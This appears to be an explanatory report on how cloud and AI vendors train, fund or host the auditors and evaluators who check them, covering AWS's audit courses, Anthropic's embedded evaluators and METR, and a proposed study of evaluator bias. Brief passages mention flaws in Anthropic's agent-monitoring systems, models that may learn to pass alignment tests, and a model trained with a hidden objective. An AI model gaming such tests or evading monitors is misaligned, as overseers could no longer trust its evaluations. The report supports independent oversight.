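Many companies that must pass security audits keep their data on computers they rent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS also teaches the auditors, through courses called the Cloud Audit Academy. Most of these auditors inspect AWS's customers, not AWS. But a customer's security depends partly on AWS, so the auditor has to decide how much of AWS's own evidence to accept.

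### The Cloud Audit Academy

AWS launched the first course in June 2019. It openly gave a commercial reason for adding a second. Customers' engineers wanted to move regulated work to its cloud, but their security and risk teams were unsure whether it would pass an audit. Many audit procedures also assumed that a company kept its computers in its own building. An auditor who follows such a procedure may ask to see a server room that her client doesn't have, or object to a system that is well protected. AWS then loses business, and the client gets a bad audit.

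AWS designed the second course for "auditors, regulators, or anyone working within a control framework", meaning a set of security requirements. The academy starts with a general introduction to the cloud, moves on to AWS's own services and then covers particular standards, such as the one for handling payment cards. Outside organizations helped to write the more advanced courses:

| Course | Developed by | Professional credits |
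|---|---|---|
| Auditing AWS (four days) | AWS and PwC | 28 (ISC2), 18 (GIAC) |
| US federal and defence systems (two days) | AWS and Deloitte | 12 (ISACA, ISC2, GIAC) |
| Payment-card systems | An AWS company and ISACA | 10 (ISACA, ISC2, GIAC) |

ISACA, ISC2 and GIAC certify auditors and security specialists, who must keep earning credits to stay certified. ISC2's best-known certificate requires 120 credits every three years, and the four-day course would provide almost a quarter of them.

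The introduction is free online, and AWS customers can ask their account manager for a one-day in-person class. AWS's *Open for registration* offered customers the federal course free for its first year.

In late November 2026, AWS's main *Cloud Audit Academy* page still listed all three levels. It no longer mentioned the professional credits that AWS had advertised in May 2024, although AWS's page for the payment-card course lists them. The federal course may be less active, since in February 2026 AWS had no dates for it and promised to announce some soon.

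The teachers seem well qualified. In 2024 AWS required them to hold current audit credentials and an AWS certificate, and to have more than five years' relevant experience. They came from an AWS subsidiary, AWS Security Assurance Services, or from AWS's partner companies. The subsidiary also helped write the payment-card course and is approved to assess companies against the payment-card standard.

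PwC and Deloitte know far more about auditing than a cloud company does, but both advise companies that are moving to the cloud, so they have little reason to add a lesson on when a client should avoid it. A PwC executive hoped the course would help customers "unlock the total value of their cloud investment".

### What auditors learn to check

*Cloud Audit Academy*, an entry in Class Central's directory of online courses, outlines the free introductory course. The first of its twelve modules explains the types of cloud service and how the provider and the customer divide responsibility. The second covers which services an audit should include. The other ten cover governance, access, data security, networks, staff devices, configuration, vulnerabilities, logging, incidents and business continuity. Every module has a lesson on "audit considerations", and the course comes with a checklist.

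This is a sensible list, and the advanced courses make it more practical. In the federal course, auditors learn what evidence AWS's tools can generate and how to check a customer's settings. If a hospital says that only five employees can delete patient records, an auditor who knows where AWS stores the permissions can look up the real number instead of accepting a screenshot the hospital chose. Training like this should make it harder for AWS's customers to mislead auditors.

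The outline has much less about checking the provider. The modules on access and networks each have a lesson on the customer's responsibilities, but no module has a lesson with an equivalent title about the provider's. No module is named for questioning a provider's evidence or for what happens when a customer needs to leave. The lessons on risk and business continuity may well touch on these subjects. A full content analysis would have to examine the lessons themselves, as Bowman did with lectures on blood pressure drugs.

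Anonymous audit notes posted online under the titles *AWS* and *Incident Response* use three of the course's module titles word for word. The notes may come from the course and show some of its detail, but nothing in them confirms this.

An auditor following these notes asks for the provider's third-party attestation. This is a report in which an outside audit firm, usually hired by the provider, confirms that certain safeguards exist and, in many cases, that they worked over a set period. The auditor checks that the report covers every service her client uses. She then tests the safeguards that the client must provide under the report's assumptions. Finally, she reviews the report alongside her own findings to see whether any safeguard remains unchecked.

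That last step is useful because the most likely gap is a task that each side thinks the other is doing. Relying on the report is also reasonable up to a point. A large provider could not let every customer's auditor inspect its data centres, and the visits would be a security risk. One thorough inspection that thousands of customers can use is cheaper and may well be better.

The notes are weaker on whether the provider reports its own failures. They suggest asking a client how it knows that its cloud provider reports every incident to it. The "best practice answer" is that earlier attestations cover the provider's reports and list them by name. But an attestation about last year shows at best that the provider had a working procedure for disclosing breaches, not that it disclosed one last month. A more demanding auditor might compare the provider's notices with the client's logs, or with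 incidents that other customers have made public.

Under the notes, the auditor also checks whether the client's contract includes an attestation report "and/or" a right to audit, but only the right to audit lets a customer investigate a doubt that the report does not resolve.

AWS gives its customers similar advice, even if the notes have nothing to do with the course. The first step in its *Customer cloud compliance governance* is to review AWS's account of how responsibility is divided, its security documentation and its compliance reports. These are the obvious documents to start with, but an auditor who goes no further will have relied entirely on material the provider supplied.

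AWS once published some of this guidance as a paper of operational checklists, which it withdrew in 2019 as out of date. In July 2020, AWS announced that a Cloud Audit Academy course had replaced the paper. A course probably teaches auditors more, but an outside critic can go through a checklist line by line in an afternoon. Checking a taught course takes longer, and the teacher may say things that are not on the slides.

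### Shared responsibility

The whole course is organized around what cloud companies call shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means protecting its own data, deciding who may see it and configuring the services it rents.

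The division of responsibilities between AWS and the customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual computer has to install security updates on its operating system. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS runs the operating system and the customer mainly manages its data and access to it.

AWS sorts safeguards into three groups. Customers fully inherit some from AWS, such as the locks on a data centre, and are solely responsible for others. The rest apply to both sides separately, so AWS trains its own staff and the customer must train its own.

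Auditors need a division of responsibilities like the one in AWS's model. Without it, an auditor might ask a small clinic to prove that its cloud provider's backup generators work, or assume that AWS had installed updates that were the clinic's job. The second mistake is more dangerous, and AWS's model makes it less likely. The model also fairly describes who can change what, since AWS cannot choose a customer's passwords.

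But the model also affects who gets blamed. Suppose a cloud company designs a storage service with a confusing switch that makes private files public, and 100 customers press it by mistake. Under the model, access settings are the customer's responsibility, so 100 auditors accurately record 100 customer errors without identifying the switch as the problem. An auditor could find the common cause only by comparing customers' cases or asking why the provider made the mistake so easy, and the model gives her no reason to do either.

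An AI developer could divide responsibility in the same way, with the developer answering for its model and customers for their instructions and uses. That would again help an evaluator work out who can fix a fault. She would still need to ask whether a product is badly designed if many careful customers misuse it.

### A certificate from outside AWS

The obvious alternative to AWS's courses is the Certificate of Cloud Auditing Knowledge (CCAK), developed by ISACA and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance. In its launch announcement, ISACA called it the first global "vendor-neutral" credential for cloud auditing. According to the *CCAK Course Outline*, candidates have two hours to answer 76 questions online under remote supervision.

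The two organizations are independent of any single cloud company, but they have ties to the industry. The Cloud Security Alliance's corporate members include cloud providers. ISACA helped AWS develop its payment-card course, and AWS recommends the CCAK to people taking it. Both organizations also earn money from training. Daniele Catteddu, the alliance's chief technology officer, told Dark Reading that members had been asking for such a programme for at least six or seven years. Customers wanted to learn how to audit cloud services, and providers wanted educated customers, according to Dark Reading's *CSA, ISACA Team Up on Cloud Auditing Certificate*.

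An auditor's independence from a cloud provider depends heavily on how she treats attestations. The last of the CCAK's nine modules covers the alliance's STAR programme, in which cloud providers publish evidence about their security. *Certificate of Cloud Auditing Knowledge (CCAK)*, a training company's outline, lists a lesson on each STAR level. Providers assess themselves at the first level, and an outside firm assesses them at the second. An auditor who knows this can tell how much independent checking supports a provider's claim. AWS's introduction has no module on grading evidence in this way.

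The difference may be smaller in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to find out which safeguards and services an assessment covers, and an auditor following the anonymous notes would also check the list of services. Under both approaches, customers rely on someone else's inspection of the provider.

The CCAK also promotes its own publisher's products. QA's *Certificate of Cloud Auditing Knowledge*, another training company's outline, lists "CSA tools" as one of five core areas, alongside governance, compliance, auditing and assurance. The course teaches auditors to use the alliance's list of security controls and understand its registry. These tools work with any cloud provider, so the bias is milder than in a course built around one company's cloud. Still, an auditor could overestimate the importance of a provider's place in the registry.

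AWS's introductory course is free. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the CCAK's online course at $649 for ISACA members and $799 for everyone else, and QA's live version starts at £1,945 plus tax. Auditors whose employers will not pay for the CCAK course can still take AWS's. Even if the neutral course is better, many people will learn from the vendor first, and some will take no other course.

There is little evidence of how AWS's courses affect participants' later behaviour. AWS reported that 1,400 people had followed the introductory course and that 91% of participants would recommend it. These figures show that participants liked the course, but not whether they later report more or fewer faults or steer their employers towards AWS.

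The studies of doctors cannot settle this either, because a doctor can prescribe the sponsor's drug the next morning, while an auditor usually arrives after her client has chosen a cloud. A direct test would have auditors trained by AWS and auditors trained elsewhere examine the same customer systems, with some faults planted in the parts the customer is responsible for and others in the parts the provider is responsible for. If the AWS-trained group found more of the customer's faults and fewer of the provider's, the course would be making auditors both more skilled and less critical.

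### Google Cloud and the British civil service

Governments have begun to accept training from technology companies on a much larger scale. On July 9, 2025, the British government announced an agreement with Google Cloud that aims to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital technology and AI by 2030 (UK government, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of 'ball and chain' legacy*). Britain has a little over half a million civil servants, so 100,000 would be nearly one in five.

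The government pays nothing for the partnership, according to Morningstar's *UK government makes deal with Google for free public services tech*. Google presumably expects to benefit in other ways. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* said the company was using its AI to expand its business with the British public sector.

A programme this large will almost certainly reach some people who buy technology and may reach some who regulate it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed the agreement and also houses the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The institute's researchers need much more specialized skills than a mass course can teach, so Google's lessons are more likely to influence officials who choose suppliers.

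The training is in some tension with the government's other aim of escaping old contracts that tie departments to outdated systems. In the announcement, reproduced in Google Cloud's *New Google Partnership Will Help Rid Taxpayer of ‘Ball and Chain’ Legacy* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, urged other companies to offer their best technology and best price. Officials who understand modern cloud services should bargain better with all of these companies. But if most of them have learned on Google's products, switching to a rival will carry the extra cost of retraining staff.

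The department announced one safeguard, that Google would have no access to public-sector data. This protects citizens' records but does not address who writes the lessons or whether officials who award contracts should take them.

### Anthropic and California's state workforce

California made a similar agreement in 2026 that does include staff training. On June 29, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that state agencies could buy Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at half price. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026) adds that Anthropic will provide free workforce training and that its developers will give agencies technical help and advice on organizing their work. Cities and counties get the same offer. In an August update, the California Governor's Office (2026) described the discount as "bundled" with the training.

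Several agencies were already using Claude. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) reports that the department used Claude to find and fix security flaws in state software, and that the motor vehicles department used it to reduce waiting times. Claude is also the first AI productivity tool that the Department of Technology is offering statewide through its new purchasing portal.

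The Department of Technology, which arranges purchases of Claude, is part of the Government Operations Agency, which has staff eligible for Anthropic's free training. About ten weeks after the announcement, Newsom signed the two laws that make the agency responsible for designating independent verification organizations and keeping the register of AI auditors. The agency must therefore decide who is competent to assess AI systems, potentially including Anthropic's. Its secretary, Nick Maduros, welcomed the partnership and said that state teams needed "the best modern tools, including Claude".

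This does not show that Anthropic has influenced the agency's choice of auditors, which the agency has yet to make. The officials who write the criteria may never take the course, and a lesson on summarizing documents would hardly change their view of what makes a good auditor. Regular use of Claude could even make them more critical, since they would see its mistakes. The risk is greater if the training also covers AI safety or how to judge whether a model is reliable, because the agency will have to judge auditors on these subjects.

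The governor's office and the Department of Technology mentioned no safeguards for the training when they announced the agreement. They did not describe the syllabus or say who would approve it, and they made no exception for staff who will work on the auditing laws. The conflict-of-interest criteria in SB 813, as GovBuddy reproduces them, cover the auditors but not the officials who designate them. The law does require the agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

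The training is free only as part of a purchase, and Maxwell (2026) noted in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* that the state had released no estimate of the costs or savings. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether buying a rival's product and paying separately for training would have been cheaper.

California could protect the auditing work without giving up the agreement. Only a small number of officials will write the criteria, so the agency could train them separately or send them to courses from several competing developers. The state could also build on its own teaching, since the governor's office says the administration has developed more than 20 AI courses for state workers. CalHR's *California Launches GenAI Training for State Employees* (2024) reports that, while preparing the training launched that year, the state's human resources department and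 its Office of Data and Innovation researched which roles, skills and knowledge generative AI would require, to help plan later courses. Planning courses around the job makes it easier to include tasks for which no AI product is suitable.

### InnovateUS

InnovateUS has trained more than 250,000 public-sector workers without a technology company doing the teaching. Its courses and workshops cover AI, data analysis and the design of public services. The workers trained include 32,981 in Washington, DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an October 2026 article by Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu about the programme's first research report.

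Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has been one of InnovateUS's funders, however. This makes InnovateUS more like a medical course supported by a drug company's grant than a course with no company funding. InnovateUS can still choose its own teachers and subjects under a grant, while an agency taking free lessons from Google Cloud or Anthropic cannot assume it will have that choice.

The programme's researchers found that public servants needed help with three things: understanding how AI fits their jobs, learning to use it, and knowing what they are allowed to do with it. A vendor can teach the second very well. But what officials are allowed to do depends on their own government's rules about privacy, records and decisions that affect people's rights, so their employer is a better source for this than the company selling the tool.

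Rainie and Porumbescu called the results on workers' confidence after training encouraging, but said the larger question of whether the training changes everyday work or improves services is still open. Confidence is an awkward measure of critical stance, because a course can make people more confident without making them better at noticing errors. The report also comes from InnovateUS's own research arm, although the arm has no obvious reason to favor one AI company over another.

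The article's other evidence has similar limits. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees who had been trained to use ChatGPT reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. They estimated the savings themselves, and the figure does not measure how many mistakes they caught or missed.

A case from Victoria, Australia, is closer to what a scrutineer needs to learn. A child protection worker with no AI training used ChatGPT to help write a report to a children's court. The worker entered confidential details about the family and did not notice that its text understated signs of danger. Rainie and Porumbescu present this as a risk of failing to train people, which is plausible, but one case cannot show that training would have prevented it. InnovateUS could test this by giving trained and untrained workers the same case notes and a draft report with a warning sign removed, then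 counting how many in each group put it back.

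## AI developers' training and funding of those who evaluate their models

Most officials in these programmes judge AI systems as a small part of a wider job, but AI developers also pay, train or host people who test their models for a living. The closest thing to a vendor training its own evaluators is Anthropic's relationship with Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic first arranged to train thousands of Accenture's staff and later chose part of the firm to evaluate its models.

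### What Accenture's staff were learning

On December 9, 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to work with Claude (Anthropic, 2025). They said the trainees would include engineers who install Claude in clients' systems, and they offered clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts". Accenture formed a separate business group for this work. It also planned to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this the company's largest deployment ever. An earlier plan that Anthropic announced with AWS and Accenture covered just over 1,400 engineers.

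Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator that works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, which means examining whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

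The evidence does not support the conclusion that Anthropic trained its own evaluators. The December announcement described the 30,000 as people who would help clients use Claude and did not mention evaluation. Faculty was not part of Accenture then. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported on January 6 that Accenture planned to buy the company, which had over 400 AI specialists and already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. Some of those specialists may have taken the Claude training since, but they were experts before it started.

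The commercial tie is a better reason for concern. Accenture makes money by installing Claude, and a damning evaluation would make Claude harder to sell. Faculty's evaluators could know this without any training from Anthropic. Accenture also planned to make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its chief technology officer, which would give him reason to care about both the evaluations and the technology Accenture installs. Accenture's partnership with OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but a finding that put businesses off advanced AI in general could still hurt its sales.

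### A billion dollars each

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity" for evaluation, or at least $200 million a year each if spread evenly. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Because the field has so few evaluators, building capacity must include hiring and training people. Money for this purpose could therefore influence what evaluators learn far more than the Claude training did. That influence would depend largely on who designs the training and whether its graduates can test any developer's models.

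Anthropic gave several reasons for the arrangement. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which a laboratory may not. An evaluator inside the company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff who made them, and so may notice problems that testing the finished product would not reveal. Anthropic added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all of the relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

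Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of funding them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, but explained that neither exists yet.

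That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If Anthropic had waited for a pooled fund, it would have had no embedded evaluators in the meantime. But five years is a long time for a stopgap, and a company that has spent a billion dollars on one system has less reason to replace it.

In October Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily meets the standard for financial independence. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $100 million a year from Anthropic would be little more than 0.1% of it. Faculty is much smaller. If that $100 million went to a unit with 400 specialists, it would be $250,000 each. The people who write the evaluations could therefore depend heavily on Anthropic even though their parent company would not.

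Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training how to pass them.

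A critic can check a lecturer's claims about blood pressure drugs against published trials, but there are far fewer agreed results against which to check a lecture on loss of control over AI. Whoever writes the first widely used course on the subject will therefore settle many open questions by choosing what to teach, and AI developers are in the best position to write it.

### Certificates in firms that also sell assurance

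Anthropic has certification deals with other consulting firms. Bain & Company joined its partner network in August 2026 at the highest level, which requires 1,000 certified practitioners, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). That is about one in 19 of Bain's 19,000 employees. The joint work covers AI strategy, modernizing technology and running AI-enabled operations. None of it is assurance, in which a firm checks a system and vouches for it.

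Deloitte is a harder case because it is also one of the largest accounting firms. Anthropic's *Service partners* lists it among the firms that help clients use Claude. In October 2025, Anthropic and Deloitte said they would create a programme to certify 15,000 Deloitte staff. Deloitte also sells AI assurance, as does its competitor KPMG. One part of such a firm could build a client's customer-service system on Claude while another part offers to check similar systems.

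The certificate itself may do little harm. Someone checking a system built on Claude should know how Claude handles permissions and what its logs record, just as an auditor of cloud systems benefits from knowing where AWS stores its settings. The requirement that a firm have a fixed number of certified staff is more worrying, because it makes the firm's status with the vendor depend on the training. Even colleagues who never took the course then have a stake in good relations with the vendor.

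Illinois's audit law forbids financial interests between auditor and developer. A regulator would have to decide whether membership in a developer's partner network counts as one. If it does, many of the firms best able to supply auditors in 2028 may have to choose between auditing Anthropic and selling its products.

### Fellowships for safety researchers

Developers train safety researchers more directly through fellowships. In December 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Anthropic announced its own programme a year later. It planned to pay a first group of 10 to 15 fellows $2,100 a week, cover their research costs and have its researchers mentor them. MATS, a nonprofit programme for new safety researchers, is independent of any developer but draws some of its mentors from Anthropic,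 Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Fellowships are much more intensive than certificate programs. A fellow may spend months with one mentor, who influences which problems she thinks are important and may later write her references. Many fellows also hope for a job, and Anthropic has said in recruitment notices that more than 40% of earlier fellows received full-time offers.

Training and funding from AI developers could make fellows either more or less critical of those companies. A developer's safety team may well hire the fellow who finds the most alarming flaw in its model, whereas a drug company does not promote a doctor for finding a new side effect. Fellows therefore have a career reason to look for flaws, but less reason to question the company's priorities, for example by asking whether it should release the model at all.

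Nobody seems to have compared former fellows with other evaluators. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to start, because many fellows publish under their own names. A researcher could check whether fellows who became evaluators report fewer faults in the models of the company that trained them than in other companies' models. The researcher would have to account for how each company chose its fellows, probably in part because they already shared its outlook.

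### METR inside Anthropic

METR does not take cash from AI developers for its evaluations, but it has close social ties to their staff. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

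METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", a statement Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, and that its roughly 35 employees are far too few to check a company with thousands.

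Gyges also thinks METR's finances are less separate from AI companies than they look. METR acknowledges that these companies have given it access and tokens, the credits for running their models that others have to buy. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's recent funding also included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

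The final objection is that Anthropic can ask METR's staff to leave, and Gyges expects them to keep that in mind. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

Despite all this, METR has criticized Anthropic repeatedly and in public:

| Date | What METR concluded |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance |
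| March 2026 | Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents had several previously unknown vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research |
| November 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold |

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR (2025), the previous review, had been milder, but METR requested more evidence during that process, which led to several revisions of both its review and Anthropic's report.

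So social ties have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. They may still have softened its criticism, since no one knows what an evaluator without friends at Anthropic would have written from the same evidence. The table also covers only subjects that both METR and Anthropic consider important, such as sabotage and automated research. METR specializes in these risks for good reasons, but if a shared outlook has led both organizations to neglect some other danger, their disagreements will not reveal it.

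Redaction limits METR more visibly. The French site Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove non-public information from the published version, and it did so heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

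METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, unlike with an ordinary confidential audit. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's complaint about opaque judgment applies here even if METR's judgment is excellent.

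The November assessment may also understate what embedded evaluators can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff that started on August 12, two months before the embedding announcement, and held about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

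### Which safeguards exist

Researchers, evaluators and developers have suggested several ways to make evaluators less dependent on developers. The rules about money are the furthest along:

| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published conflict-of-interest policy under the AEF-1 standard | In use, for example at Transluce |
| Recusal of people with a significant financial interest | In use at Transluce |
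| Accredited certificate in testing advanced AI models | None appears to exist |
| Blind proficiency tests for AI evaluators | Proposed |
| Pooled fund that pays for evaluations | Proposed |

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. For example, the *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or if they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest in it. Transluce as an organization holds no equity in AI developers, and it promises to disclose any paid evaluation and any free computing it uses.

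The policy also shows that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies themselves, so a rule covering only company payments would have missed this 38% of its revenue.

There are still gaps. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if she worked there when she gave the money, so the 38% would exclude a gift from someone who left the month before, even if all her wealth is in the company's shares. The policy also does not mention courses, certificates or fellowships. Transluce asks staff to report potential conflicts of interest, and one former Anthropic fellow might reasonably report her fellowship, but another might not think of it as a conflict. One extra line on who trained each evaluator would fix this.

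Certification is less developed. ISO/IEC 17024, the general standard for certifying people, already contains rules for separating the teacher from the examiner. In 2025 ISACA launched a certificate in AI auditing for people who already hold an audit qualification, but it covers a company's controls over its AI rather than the behaviour of an advanced model. An exam on model behaviour needs right answers, and Cotra's argument suggests that examiners would struggle to agree on them. They could start with skills that are easier to mark, such as finding a known fault in a system log.

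A blind proficiency test would measure the same skill in ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs such tests by mixing mock cases with real ones, so analysts do not know when they are being tested. Researchers can already plant faults in AI models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could not see the model's internal workings or its training data. This was not a blind test, because all four teams knew there was something to find.

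To make such a test blind, a developer would have to put a faulty version of its system into a real evaluation. The developer would then know about the fault and could hint at it to the evaluators or help them more than usual. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the fault and the date at random and telling as few of the developer's staff as possible.

Nobody yet runs a pooled fund for AI evaluations like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors. The nearest equivalent is probably the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. It gives research grants and does not pay for audits. The British government pays for its own AI Security Institute, but that is not a system for funding private evaluators.

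A pooled fund would also have to assign evaluators to developers, as the Gujarat trial did, or developers could still choose lenient ones. The fund might also spend all its money on audits rather than teaching. Setting aside even 5% for courses would provide $5 million from every $100 million, probably enough to write an independent curriculum and keep it up to date.

### A study that could settle the question

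A randomized experiment could show whether a vendor's course makes evaluators less critical, which none of these safeguards shows. The design below is this report's illustration, and its detection rates are invented.

Researchers recruit people who are about to become AI evaluators and randomly assign each to one of two courses of equal length. A vendor writes one course, and a university with no funding from AI developers writes the other. Three months later, all the participants examine the same one of the vendor's AI systems, in which the researchers have planted a serious fault. Neither course's teachers know what the fault is. The researchers record whether each participant reports the fault in writing, and the report is marked by someone who doesn't know which course the participant took.

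Suppose that 60% of the people who took the independent course report the fault, compared with 50% of those who took the vendor's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the researchers need this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary, and the last term is the difference squared. Because of that square, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people:

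| Vendor's course | Independent course | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |

Two groups of 385 make 770 people, more than 20 times METR's entire staff. To have 770 left after a fifth dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 960. There may not be that many working evaluators of advanced models, so the study would probably have to use trainees, such as auditors from accounting firms who are moving into AI. A large consulting firm could supply enough people on its own, as 770 is less than 3% of the 30,000 Accenture staff due to learn Claude.

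Planting ten faults for each person to find would provide more information than planting one, but not ten times as much, because people who are good at finding one fault tend to be good at finding others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between a person's results, ten faults would reduce the number of people needed per group from 385 to about 108. The researchers should also include parts of the system without faults so that they can count false alarms.

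To tell leniency from ignorance, the researchers could plant an equally difficult fault in a rival company's system and have everyone examine both:

| Course | Faults found in the vendor's system | Faults found in the rival's system |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 60% |
| Vendor's, if it taught people less | 50% | 50% |
| Vendor's, if it made them lenient towards the vendor | 50% | 60% |

Detecting the leniency in the last row requires about 760 people per group if each person looks for one fault in each system, because the researchers are now comparing two differences, each with its own random error. Planting more faults would reduce the number of people needed here too.

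A third group who took no course would make the results more useful to a regulator, since the alternative to a vendor's free course is often no course at all. If this group found 30% of the faults and people who took the vendor's course found 50%, the vendor's course would be worth having until someone could offer the independent one.

The pressure of real work is the hardest part to imitate. The researchers could recreate some of it by telling participants truthfully that the vendor recruits from the course and will read their signed reports. They would have to tell both groups this, so that any difference between the groups still came from the teaching.

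A finding of no difference between the groups would rule out a large effect of the vendor's course on the reporting of that fault, but not a drop from 50% to 45%. With 385 people in each group and both groups finding about half the faults, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven percentage points either side of zero.
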